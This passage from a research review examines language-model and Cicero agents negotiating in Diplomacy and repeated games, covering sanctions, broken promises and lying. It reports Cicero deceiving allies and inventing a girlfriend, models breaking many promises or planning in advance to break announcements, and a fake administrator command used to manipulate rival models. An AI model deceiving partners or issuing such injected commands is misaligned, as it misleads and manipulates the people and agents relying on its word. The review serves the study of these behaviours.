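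Standard Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but the Learned Deviator's thresholds lead it to break agreements at a similar point, when the victim would find it hard to respond. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do this too, keeping their promises for most of the game before one crucial betrayal. They suggest that people and programs behave alike because the game rewards a breach at such moments.

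Language models can also break contracts that nobody enforces. In the experiment by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, a Claude Opus 5 agent playing a caterer made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

### Whether sanctions make agents honest

Bachrach and Kramár introduce the study by claiming that punishing agents that break promises "helps keep them honest". If honesty means keeping contracts, the results support this for games with six sanctioning agents, but they don't show that the Learned Deviator is honest in any deeper sense. It checks for a profitable breach throughout the game, and the threat of retaliation only makes it wait. Against Baseline Negotiators, which never retaliate, the same kind of calculation led Conditional Deviators to break contracts freely and win two to three times as often.

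The Learned Deviator is also hard to identify in advance, because it follows exactly the same procedure as a Baseline Negotiator until its two conditions are met. A partner that had watched it keep every contract for 80 turns would have no evidence from its behaviour that it was about to break one.

Sanctions also hurt the agent that imposes them. In the example with actions X and Y, the sanctioning agent lowers its own chance of winning by 0.03 and the deviator's by 0.10. If the seven players' chances add up to one, the other five gain 0.13 between them without doing anything, so each of them would rather have someone else punish the deviator.

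Evolutionary biologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do and gradually replace them. Once few punishers remain, free riding becomes advantageous again.

Kramár and colleagues examined whether something similar could happen to their agents if they kept learning. A sanctioning agent could start breaking its own contracts, as the Learned Deviator does, or it could stop punishing others when doing so hurt its own results. They concluded that a population of sanctioning agents is only near equilibrium, because an agent can gain slightly by changing its behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable.

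Even a small incentive could matter over a long period of learning. As long as nobody breaks a contract, sanctioning agents and Baseline Negotiators play identically, so learning favours neither. The number of sanctioning agents could fall by chance, with no visible effect, until too few were left to deter a deviator.

DeepMind's experiments do not show whether agents would choose to punish, because the designers programmed them to do so. Language models have had that choice in other experiments. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), for instance, describes games in which a model can spend one token to take three from another player. The paper notes that a rational agent might prefer to let others spend the token.

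In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested sanctions at the same price in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds, and each could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. The table gives honest agents' average total gain under some of the arrangements.

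| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator that agents can ask to carry out a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Courts | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

Sanctions came last of the eight arrangements tested. They were already doing worst in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added programs that cheated every time and that no punishment could have deterred.

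Ng and Shen blame free riding, saying that agents left the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had used the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as it did with messages alone, but it did far worse. The cost of punishing and of being punished may account for some of the loss. The ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once and used a single model.

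*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment among language-model agents works in the opposite way to the human institution it is meant to model. A designer who relies on sanctions therefore needs some agents that will punish at a loss to themselves and others that respond to punishment by cooperating.

### Repeated games, reputation and courts

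Kramár and colleagues suggest three additions that might keep cooperation from eroding: playing several games against the same opponents, tracking trust and reputation, and setting up something like a court to remedy broken contracts.

Repeated games address late breaches. If France wins one game by betraying England, England can refuse to cooperate with it in the next. This works best if nobody knows which game will be the last, since a late betrayal in a known final game would go unpunished, just as in a single game. England also has to be able to recognise France when they meet again, which it couldn't do in anonymous games.

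Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who kept switching to the language models that scored best in repeated games. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, which is almost full cooperation. This suggests that stronger competition need not undermine cooperation when partners meet again. But both players can gain in these games, whereas only one player can win Diplomacy.

Reputation was a weak substitute. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated less when they could see more of a partner's history, including how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A reputation system for Diplomacy would have reliable data, because a program can check every contract against the orders. But it would still need agents that treat a player better for keeping its contracts, and it would give little warning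 of a player that keeps every contract until it breaks the last important one.

An advantage of courts is that victims don't have to carry out the punishment themselves. In Ng and Shen's market, a victim paid one unit to file a complaint. A guilty defendant lost five and the victim received three, while anyone who filed an invalid complaint paid a fine of two. Cheats rarely faced complaints, and the researchers think the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged victims from filing them. Contracts over exact moves would make a court easier to run, since it could compare the orders with the contract automatically and would not need a filing fee to deter doubtful claims.

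However, a Diplomacy court would need a penalty that still deters cheating near the end of the game, and a fine in supply centres doesn't matter to a player that has just won. The mediator in Ng and Shen's market avoids this problem by carrying out both sides of the exchange when both traders submit a deal to it. Neither trader can then cheat, so their agreement is in effect binding again.

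## Negotiation in free natural language

Free-text press lets players send any sentence they like. At level 20 of DAIDE, France could offer to support England's attack on the Ruhr but say little else about it. In free text, it can also explain why the attack suits both countries, apologise for last year's quarrel and plan a joint war against Italy in 1905. It can just as easily invent a Turkish plot, with fabricated quotations, or make up an excuse for failing to order support.

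A language model that negotiates in free text may also treat a rival's message as an instruction. It interprets whatever text it receives, whereas a DAIDE bot responds to a code only in the ways its programmer wrote.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play free-text Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combined a planner, much like the one in Diplodocus, with a language model that wrote the messages. The model was very small by current standards, at 2.7 billion parameters, but Cicero is still a useful case because its designers tried to make it honest by controlling what the model wrote about.

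During each negotiation period, Cicero worked through these steps.

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and from its conversations.
2. It chose the orders for its own units that did best against those predictions.
3. For the player it was writing to, it put together an intent, which consisted of the orders it planned to give and the orders it hoped that player would give.
4. Its language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intent.
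5. Filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave too much away.
6. Whenever it sent or received a message, it planned again from the first step. When time ran out, it submitted the orders from its latest plan.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to support an English attack on the Ruhr. The intent contains both the support order and the attack, and the language model might turn it into a friendly offer of help. If France plans to hold in Burgundy instead, the intent contains the hold order, and the model should write a different message.

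The model learned this link from 40,408 human games containing nearly 13 million messages. Nobody had recorded what the players intended, so the team had to label each message with an intent. It trained a separate network to predict orders from conversations, using only cases that a lie detector classified as truthful, and labelled every message with that network's predictions. The players' actual orders would have been bad labels, because if a French player promised support and then took Belgium, the model would have learned to promise support when it planned to take Belgium. On a small test set, the network's labels matched the messages 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

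Cicero's planner and language model communicated in something like a fixed vocabulary, because an intent contains only orders, although its rivals received ordinary English. The planner could request a message about the Ruhr, but not flattery or an invented excuse. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore describe the scope for manipulation through intents as limited to plans in a board game. The language model could still add flattery or excuses of its own, since it had learned to write from people.

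### How its promises could fail

Cicero predicted the other players using the same kind of penalty for unusual play as Diplodocus, but its policy imitating people also took the conversation into account. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England's fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero expects England to attack and attacks Edinburgh. Cicero estimated how people act after such a conversation and whether the speaker would gain by doing something else, without classifying any message as honest or deceptive.

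Cicero's own promises affected its orders in a similar way. Playing France, it chose the orders $a$ that maximised

$$u_F(a, \pi_{-F}) + \lambda \log \tau_F(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003,$$

where $u_F$ is France's expected score, $\pi_{-F}$ is the predicted play of the other six powers, and $\tau_F(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose $a$ after the same conversation.

With such a small $\lambda$, a promise had little effect on Cicero's moves. Suppose Cicero is playing France and has promised to support England, and that people in its position would give the support 90 percent of the time and seize Belgium 1 percent of the time. The second term is then higher for keeping the promise by $0.003 \times \ln 90$, or about 0.0135. If expected scores run from 0 to 1, Cicero seizes Belgium whenever that raises its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues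 kept the weight low so that Cicero could depart from people's usual moves when those moves were poor.

Cicero could also make a promise it intended to keep and change its plans a minute later. Playing France, it might promise England support, then receive a better offer from Germany and plan an attack on Belgium instead. The design had no rule requiring Cicero to warn England that it had abandoned the promise.

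Sometimes a message didn't match even the current plan. Experts rated unfiltered messages that three versions of the language model wrote for 126 positions.

| What the model could use | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

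With intents, about 7 percent of messages still conflicted with Cicero's current plan. In a separate test, a filter for such conflicts caught 65 percent of them and rejected 24 percent of all messages. If the two tests are comparable, roughly 3 percent of the messages that passed the filter still conflicted with the plan.

A program that writes only about its real plans may also warn its victims. Cicero therefore recalculated how the players would respond to each candidate message, and discarded messages that made its planned orders less valuable. If Cicero was playing France and planned to seize Belgium, this filter would tend to block a message saying so. Cicero could then mislead England without writing anything false, by discussing Italy and not mentioning Belgium.

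### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game. No game continued past the game year 1908, and scoring used the squares of the players' supply-centre counts, as in the Diplodocus tournament. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

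Cicero's opponents did not know it was a program. The website told users in general terms that the site took part in AI research, but the team revealed Cicero only after the experiment. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat it differently if they knew it was a program. In earlier no-press games, some players had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. No message during the 40 games showed that anyone suspected Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

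The short negotiation periods probably helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted itself or misread the board, but Bakhtin and colleagues think these mistakes didn't look suspicious because players were under time pressure and people make similar mistakes. Cicero's scores don't show how much its messages contributed compared with its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues later examined that question in 24 more games with people. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that these games involved 200 hours of play and more than 27,000 messages.

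### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject both claims. They reviewed transcripts from the experiment and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar".

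Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero seems to have intended to break its promise to England when it made it. They argue that it can't simply have changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany before it reassured England.

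England was deceived about its safety, but Cicero's design allows other explanations of how this happened. Its planner considered only the current turn. When an intent covered later turns, the orders for those turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise to help if someone attacked later might not have reflected any plan. Cicero also planned again after every message, and could have switched away from the attack and back to it. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is correct, though the intents behind each message might.

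Other examples look more like abandoned promises. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This may have been a false excuse, since the language model had no record of why the planner had chosen the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions.

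Cicero also told at least one falsehood about something outside the game. After its computers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Checking messages against planned orders could not have caught this reply because it had nothing to do with orders. No DAIDE level below free text could have expressed it.

The two sides disagree partly because they describe different things. Meta describes how Cicero composed a message, which was supposed to fit its plan at the time. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whatever happens inside the program. By that definition, habitually making sincere promises and quickly dropping them can be deceptive.

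The examples are strong evidence against any claim that Cicero would not betray its allies, but weak evidence about how often it did. Park and colleagues selected exchanges instead of counting them, and two of their main examples come from a single game. The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" is just as hard to check, because Meta's main paper gives no rate of lies or broken promises. Even if most of Cicero's messages were honest, a few dishonest ones could have caused most of the harm to other players.

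### How often people lie

Peskov and colleagues found that people also lie in only about one in twenty messages, which comes to roughly 70 lies per game, or ten per player. Lies about moves made up only 1.7 percent of all messages. Recipients recorded whether they believed what they read, and a program trained on the games could detect lies nearly as well as people could.

Cicero did not label its own messages, so there is no figure for its 40 games that is directly comparable to the human one. A rough estimate is that 3 percent of its messages conflicted with its plan, but this leaves out promises it later abandoned and false claims, such as having a girlfriend.

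### General language models

Cicero needed a specially trained planner and millions of human messages, but later language models can play without any training on Diplomacy. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, which launched in June 2025, entered 18 of them in free-text games and allowed each player up to five messages per negotiation phase. From watching the games, its creator had the impression that OpenAI's o3 was scheming and manipulative and that Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory.

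*Democratizing Diplomacy* reports measurements from a test harness, which is software that describes the game to a language model and turns the model's answers into messages and orders. For each unit, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces and the nearest enemies and supply centres. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

After each round of talks, the model summarises what the players agreed and notes whether it intends to keep its side of any agreement. The harness warns the model that it won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so the summary has to include anything important.

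In the standard setup, the model being tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and the games stopped at the end of 1925. A model's score was the number of years it survived, plus its supply centres, plus the number of years left if it won early. Counting years from 1900, a France that survived to the end with 14 centres would score 39.

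OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, while the weakest model, Gemma-3-12B, averaged 29.4. The leading models had margins of error of about three points, so their exact order means little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models are far more capable.

### Promises made and broken

The researchers also measured how often four models kept their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used only the one it was most confident about. Another copy compared the promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

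Each cell in the table gives the share of that type of promise that the model broke and, in brackets, that type's share of all the model's promises. The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small follow from their other figures.

| Model | Defence, such as not attacking | Neutrality | Joint attacks | Support for another player | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% (15%) | 10% (42%) | 60% (25%) | 66% (18%) | 35% |
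| Qwen3 | 34% (8%) | 25% (49%) | 62% (26%) | 74% (18%) | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% (28%) | 23% (32%) | 78% (5%) | 76% (35%) | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% (13%) | 30% (30%) | 62% (48%) | 72% (8%) | 51% |

Part of the difference between models comes from the kinds of promises they made. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate, but Kimi-K2 made nearly twice as many of them. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and broken each type as often as before, its overall rate of broken promises would have been about 40 percent, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two models.

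The models keep the promises that limit them least, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that this is because they understand strategic costs. A simpler explanation may be that these promises are easier to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time under the original instructions. A promise of support requires an exact order, and the harness did not list the possible supports for other powers' units, so the model had to work them out. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders. A sincere but clumsy player would therefore also tend to keep promises of neutrality and break promises of support.

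The judges could have counted broken promises that no player would recognise. The first judge's instructions treated phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. If France suggested an attack and dropped the idea after England declined, the judges could have recorded a broken promise. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed moderately well, but all three were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so the check tested the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

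The rates also depend on the researchers' instructions to the models. The standard instructions were to pursue world domination and "expand aggressively".

The models' rate of 35 to 51 percent is the share of selected promises that did not match the next orders, whether because of a lie, a change of plan or a mistake. The human rate in Peskov and colleagues' games is the share of all messages that the writers knew to be lies. Because the two rates measure different things, they do not show that the models were seven to ten times as dishonest as the people.

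The private notes could help separate these cases. If France promises England support and writes in its summary that it won't deliver, the promise was false from the start. The judges that calculated the betrayal rates saw only promises and actions. *When Agents Lie* (2026) compared private plans with public announcements and actions in other repeated games, where three language models recorded a plan, made an announcement and then acted. When the models departed from an announcement, they had usually already written in the plan that they would. This was true of more than 90 percent of departures in the conditions with the most deception, though the share varied with the game and the group of players.

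*Democratizing Diplomacy* also describes two contrasting games played by Kimi-K2. As France, it threatened Italy with war unless two Italian armies withdrew. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied, but France later invaded anyway. As Turkey against o3's Russia, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, but Russia then attacked Ankara. When Turkey had one unit left, Russia asked Turkey to disband it in exchange for an honourable exit and a promise not to pester Turkey in future games. Kimi-K2 agreed and also passed on information about Italy.

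The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones, but two games with different countries and positions are little evidence for that. Russia's last offer does show what free text permits. It contained a promise about future games, which a contract over next-turn moves cannot include and nobody can check against the orders.

### When a message poses as a command

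A separate experiment tested which kinds of message could change another model's attitude. The researchers set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve relations using an assigned method. Depending on the version, this was an appeal to reason, empathy or fairness, a sincere apology, or a lie. In the last version, the researchers gave it a message that posed as an administrator's command that the recipient had to obey.

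Three models took turns playing Turkey, with 20 trials for each method, while Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

The false command worked in 31 percent of attempts, and lies worked in 11 percent. Apologies also worked clearly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. When Gemini-2.5-Pro or DeepSeek-R1 played Turkey, an ordinary method could succeed about as often as the command, but the command shifted relationships more than twice as far. GPT-4.1-mini hardly persuaded anyone without the command.

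A false command is a lie about the sender's authority, but it works differently from a lie about a Turkish plot. An invented plot changes what a player believes about the board, while a false command exploits the way a language model receives both its designer's instructions and its rivals' messages as text, and may fail to keep them apart. DAIDE bots don't have this weakness because their codes can only express what the language defines. Restricting the messages an agent can receive may therefore protect it from false commands, which restricting the messages it sends cannot do.

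Mistral-Small was the only target, and it had no instructions about resisting such messages. The experiment measured how it rated Turkey but not what it ordered afterwards, so a power could have stopped calling Turkey an enemy and still attacked it.

### Which kinds of talk go with success

Knowing which kinds of message correlate with good results helps a designer restrict free text without making an agent much weaker. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,000 human games. They compared several language models' judgements of 128 messages with those of three experts, then used Qwen3-8B to mark eight tactics in the players' messages. Finally, they related each player's tactics to the number of supply centres the player gained or lost during the game year.

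A correlation of 0 in the table means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The last column compares the tactics with the DAIDE levels below free text.

| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Can DAIDE express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves and plans | 0.24 | Yes |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | No |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | Partly |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | Partly, at the highest levels |
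| Apologising | 0.18 | Only when asked to explain moves |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | No |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | Hardly |
| Sharing opinions and feelings | 0.13 | Hardly |

Discussing moves correlated most strongly with players' gains, and it is also the tactic that a fixed vocabulary handles best. This suggests that a restricted channel can keep much of the value of negotiation, but the study does not establish it. Even this correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains. A program given data on all the tactics was right about 61 percent of the time when predicting whether a player would gain centres, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

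All eight correlations are positive, and players who used more of any tactic also wrote much more. Talking may help players win, but players who are doing well may also have more allies to talk to. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners and losers when they held the same number of centres. The winners still used more of the tactics, but they may also have had more skill or better positions, which the number of centres doesn't measure.

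The team also had three fairly small language models write replies in 1,000 human negotiations. The replies from all three contained less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people's did. The model that differed most from people was trained mainly for mathematical and coding problems, and it also differed strongly in how much it discussed moves and shared information.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 messages from periods in which the human writer had gained supply centres, which made the models' style more like that of people. They did not test whether the trained models played better. Because they selected the messages by results rather than honesty, a lie that helped a player gain a centre could become a training example. Meta had tried to keep lies out of the labels that linked Cicero's messages to its plans.

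## Experiments that change the channel and keep the players the same

In games against people, Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27 percent without messages, and Cicero had an average of 25.8 percent with free text. These scores don't show that a program does better without messages, because the two programs were trained differently, faced different people, and played under different rules for ending the game. Only one of the two groups of people knew that a program was playing.

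Rates of deception are even harder to compare, because some researchers have measured them per contract, others per message or per promise. A player who adds small talk lowers their rate of lies per message without becoming more honest.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out what a communication rule does, researchers have to change the rule and keep the rest of the experiment the same:

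- the agent, including its networks, its search and its instructions
- the opponents, what they may say and what they know about the agent
- the countries, the length of the game and the scoring
- the measure of deception, and whether it counts per message, per promise or per game

Experimenters also have to decide which players lose the channel. If one agent is silenced while its rivals keep talking, the experiment measures how much worse that agent does without communication. Silencing all seven changes the game for everyone, and an agent may do better because its rivals can no longer organise against it. Kramár and colleagues kept the networks the same and mixed negotiators with silent agents, so their experiment comes close to a fair test of playing strength, but only for a channel that carries contracts.

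### Cicero with its messages cut down

Wongkamjan and colleagues changed Cicero's channel in 180 games that it played against copies of itself. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. In 60 games, these three used ordinary English. In another 60, a filter let their messages through only if they were about actions in the game. In the last 60, the three copies sent messages chosen at random from old human games, matched to the countries involved and the year.

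The filter used a parser that translates English into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to whom. The team had added Diplomacy terms such as "betray" and "threaten" to the notation and trained the parser on some of the annotated human messages described earlier. The filtered channel therefore resembles fixed-vocabulary press, but it is looser than DAIDE because a message can omit details such as a unit's location.

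Each game stopped after 14 movement turns. The researchers then estimated how many supply centres a player gained from its channel and how many from its country. Neither real channel differed significantly from random messages. The filtered channel did best, with 0.2 more centres than random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

This is good evidence that Cicero's messages mattered less than which country it played, but the messages could still have given a useful benefit. The average player holds just under five centres when all 34 have owners, so a gain of 0.9 centres would be almost a fifth more. Random messages are also a different baseline from silence, because Cicero uses conversations to predict other players' orders and nonsense could make those predictions worse.

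Talk could also do little to help a player because the recipients were unlikely to act on it. Each talker had only two partners who could reply, and both were copies of Cicero. Jonathan May, a co-author, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

USC Viterbi also describes runs in which Cicero could send no messages or only basic strategic information, and reports no significant effect on its score. These are probably the same Cicero-only games, because Wongkamjan and colleagues list the equivalent test against people as a future experiment. They planned five to ten games with the filtered channel, which would be too few to detect anything but a very large drop. A program that normally wins 83 percent of its games could easily win anywhere from six to all ten of ten games by chance.

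### Cicero and people in the same games

In another 24 games, Cicero kept its full channel and played against people. These games compare two kinds of player under the same communication rule, so they can't show what restricting the channel would do. However, they provide the most careful measurements of how Cicero used the channel.

People filled 69 of the 168 seats and Cicero filled the other 99. Each game took about three hours. Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they were planning, and the researchers logged Cicero's intents. People also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

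Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59 percent of the seats and would have won about 14 if it had been no better than its opponents. The gap in average final centres was largest for Austria, where Cicero had 7.9 and people had 1.0. As Italy they were almost level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

The planned orders allowed the team to measure persuasion. Suppose France suggests that England attack the Ruhr. If $a$ is that attack, France has persuaded England when

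$$a \notin A_E^{\text{plan}} \quad \text{and} \quad a \in A_E^{\text{final}},$$

where $A_E^{\text{plan}}$ contains England's orders before the talks and $A_E^{\text{final}}$ the orders it submits. England might have changed its mind for another reason, so the measure can give France too much credit. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8 percent of their messages.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
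|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is less persuasive and less deceptive than people, but the evidence on deception is weaker. When an expert checked a sample, about half of the cases flagged by the program that detects broken commitments were false alarms, and the program had missed nearly three in ten real ones. It also couldn't detect a false promise of alliance, such as one that a human playing Italy made to Cicero, which was playing Turkey.

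Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it also sent more messages, about 205 per seat compared with about 107. If we divide the flagged commitments by seats instead of messages, each copy of Cicero broke 1.3 per game and each person broke 1.4.

People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to one another. The paper reports these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are about 5.3 and 2.0 percent, a smaller but still large difference. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges. Since the same people lied at different rates to different recipients over the same channel, researchers who changed the opponents along with the communication rule could mistake one effect for the other.

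Asking the recipients wouldn't solve the problem. They suspected a lie in 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 percent of those from other people, even though people ranked higher than Cicero for broken commitments. Recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that people told one another.

### o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without messages

*Democratizing Diplomacy* includes an experiment that silences all seven players. When messages were allowed, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 scored almost the same playing France, but the other powers had a much better opinion of o3, even when it had a large army. The researchers suspected that these friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies, so they reran the benchmark without messages.

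| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability that either model would lead by at least this much if the two were equally good. Three points are worth three supply centres.

The results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. One lead is statistically significant and the other isn't, but the researchers did not test whether the two leads differ. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them. The lead changed by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so a rough test of the change gives a p-value of about 0.4. With only 20 games per model, a change that large could easily be chance.

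The result may also depend on the opponents. A strong model may not need allies against players as weak as Devstral-Small. Against better ones, o3's good relations might be worth more than the conquests it gave up, so messages could increase its lead.

Even a real change would have more than one possible explanation, because a smaller lead could mean that messages hurt o3 or that they helped Kimi-K2. Without messages, for example, Kimi-K2 can't make threats like the one it made to Italy.

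Messages may also distract a model. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and negotiation tests that includes Diplomacy, reports that extensive social interaction can make the reasoning of OpenAI's older model o1, otherwise a strong planner, less coherent. If friendship restrains o3, it should spare friendly neighbours more often than equally exposed hostile ones, whereas distraction should make its orders worse against everyone.

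The friendship hypothesis matters for safety because it implies that closing the channel could make an agent such as o3 more aggressive, since an agent that cannot talk would have no friendships to discourage it from attacking.

### Short messages in repeated games

Outside Diplomacy, researchers can run thousands of short games and change only the messages. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) did this with four small language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game in which each chose A or B. In half of the 19,200 matches, each player first sent the other a non-binding message of one sentence.

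The four games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma, where choosing B always earns more points, to one called Harmony, where choosing A always does. The researchers mainly measured how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42.2 percent without messages to 72.3 percent with them, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points.

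Much of this improvement comes from two models that played strangely in silence. Without messages, 91.5 percent of Qwen's players and 83.2 percent of Granite's changed their action after every round. They usually did so even in Harmony, where there is never a reason to choose B. For these models, messages seem to have corrected a malfunction more than they resolved a conflict of interest. Gemma and Falcon were steadier without messages, and their cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose by only about ten percentage points.

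Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They took decisions from matches with messages, replaced the latest message and recalculated the probability of each action. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, starting with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. For Falcon, the irrelevant sentences had about as much effect as the real message. If an experiment only compares talk with silence, researchers can therefore mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of communication.

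Messages didn't always help. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 showed significantly less switching and five showed significantly more, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation. The study did not check whether players did what their messages said, so it provides evidence about cooperation but not about deception.

### Announcements that agents do not follow

The experiment in *When Agents Lie* compared each agent's private plan, announcement and action. Five agents played ten rounds of a game. They were copies of GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, and each group used either one model or a mix.

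Agents usually planned in advance to break their announcements, but how often they broke them depended heavily on the game. Claude kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9 percent in one where somebody has to volunteer to accept a loss. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent when five diners split a restaurant bill equally. It was also the main exception to advance planning, because in the volunteering game it had planned only 4.5 percent of its departures. The rest look more like abandoned promises.

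The restaurant game also shows that a broken announcement need not hurt anyone. Each agent earns 3 points if everybody orders the cheap meal and 2 if everybody orders the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4 percent of their announcements and still earned 2.99 points each.

Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, almost all of them began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal, so their announcements were all true. They earned 2 points each throughout.

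A lone Llama agent did much worse. It tended to follow the others' announcements, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 points per round while they earned 2.62. Across all games and groups, *When Agents Lie* reports gaps of up to 5 points. Announcing last, after hearing the others, increased Llama's losses. It seems to have treated the announcements as commitments, while the others treated them as cheap talk.

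Every condition included announcements, so the experiment can't show how the same agents would have behaved without them. The plans are also self-reported. The models were asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to comparing deception under two kinds of communication. When models had to make announcements, their private plans foreshadowed more than 96 percent of the deception. When the same models could talk freely while gathering resources in a simulated world, the figure was below 5 percent. The planned deception that remained was mostly omission, which a check of individual messages would miss. The communication rule can't account for the whole difference, because the game changed too. The simulation gave agents their goals as a story instead of a table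 of payoffs.

### The comparison nobody has run

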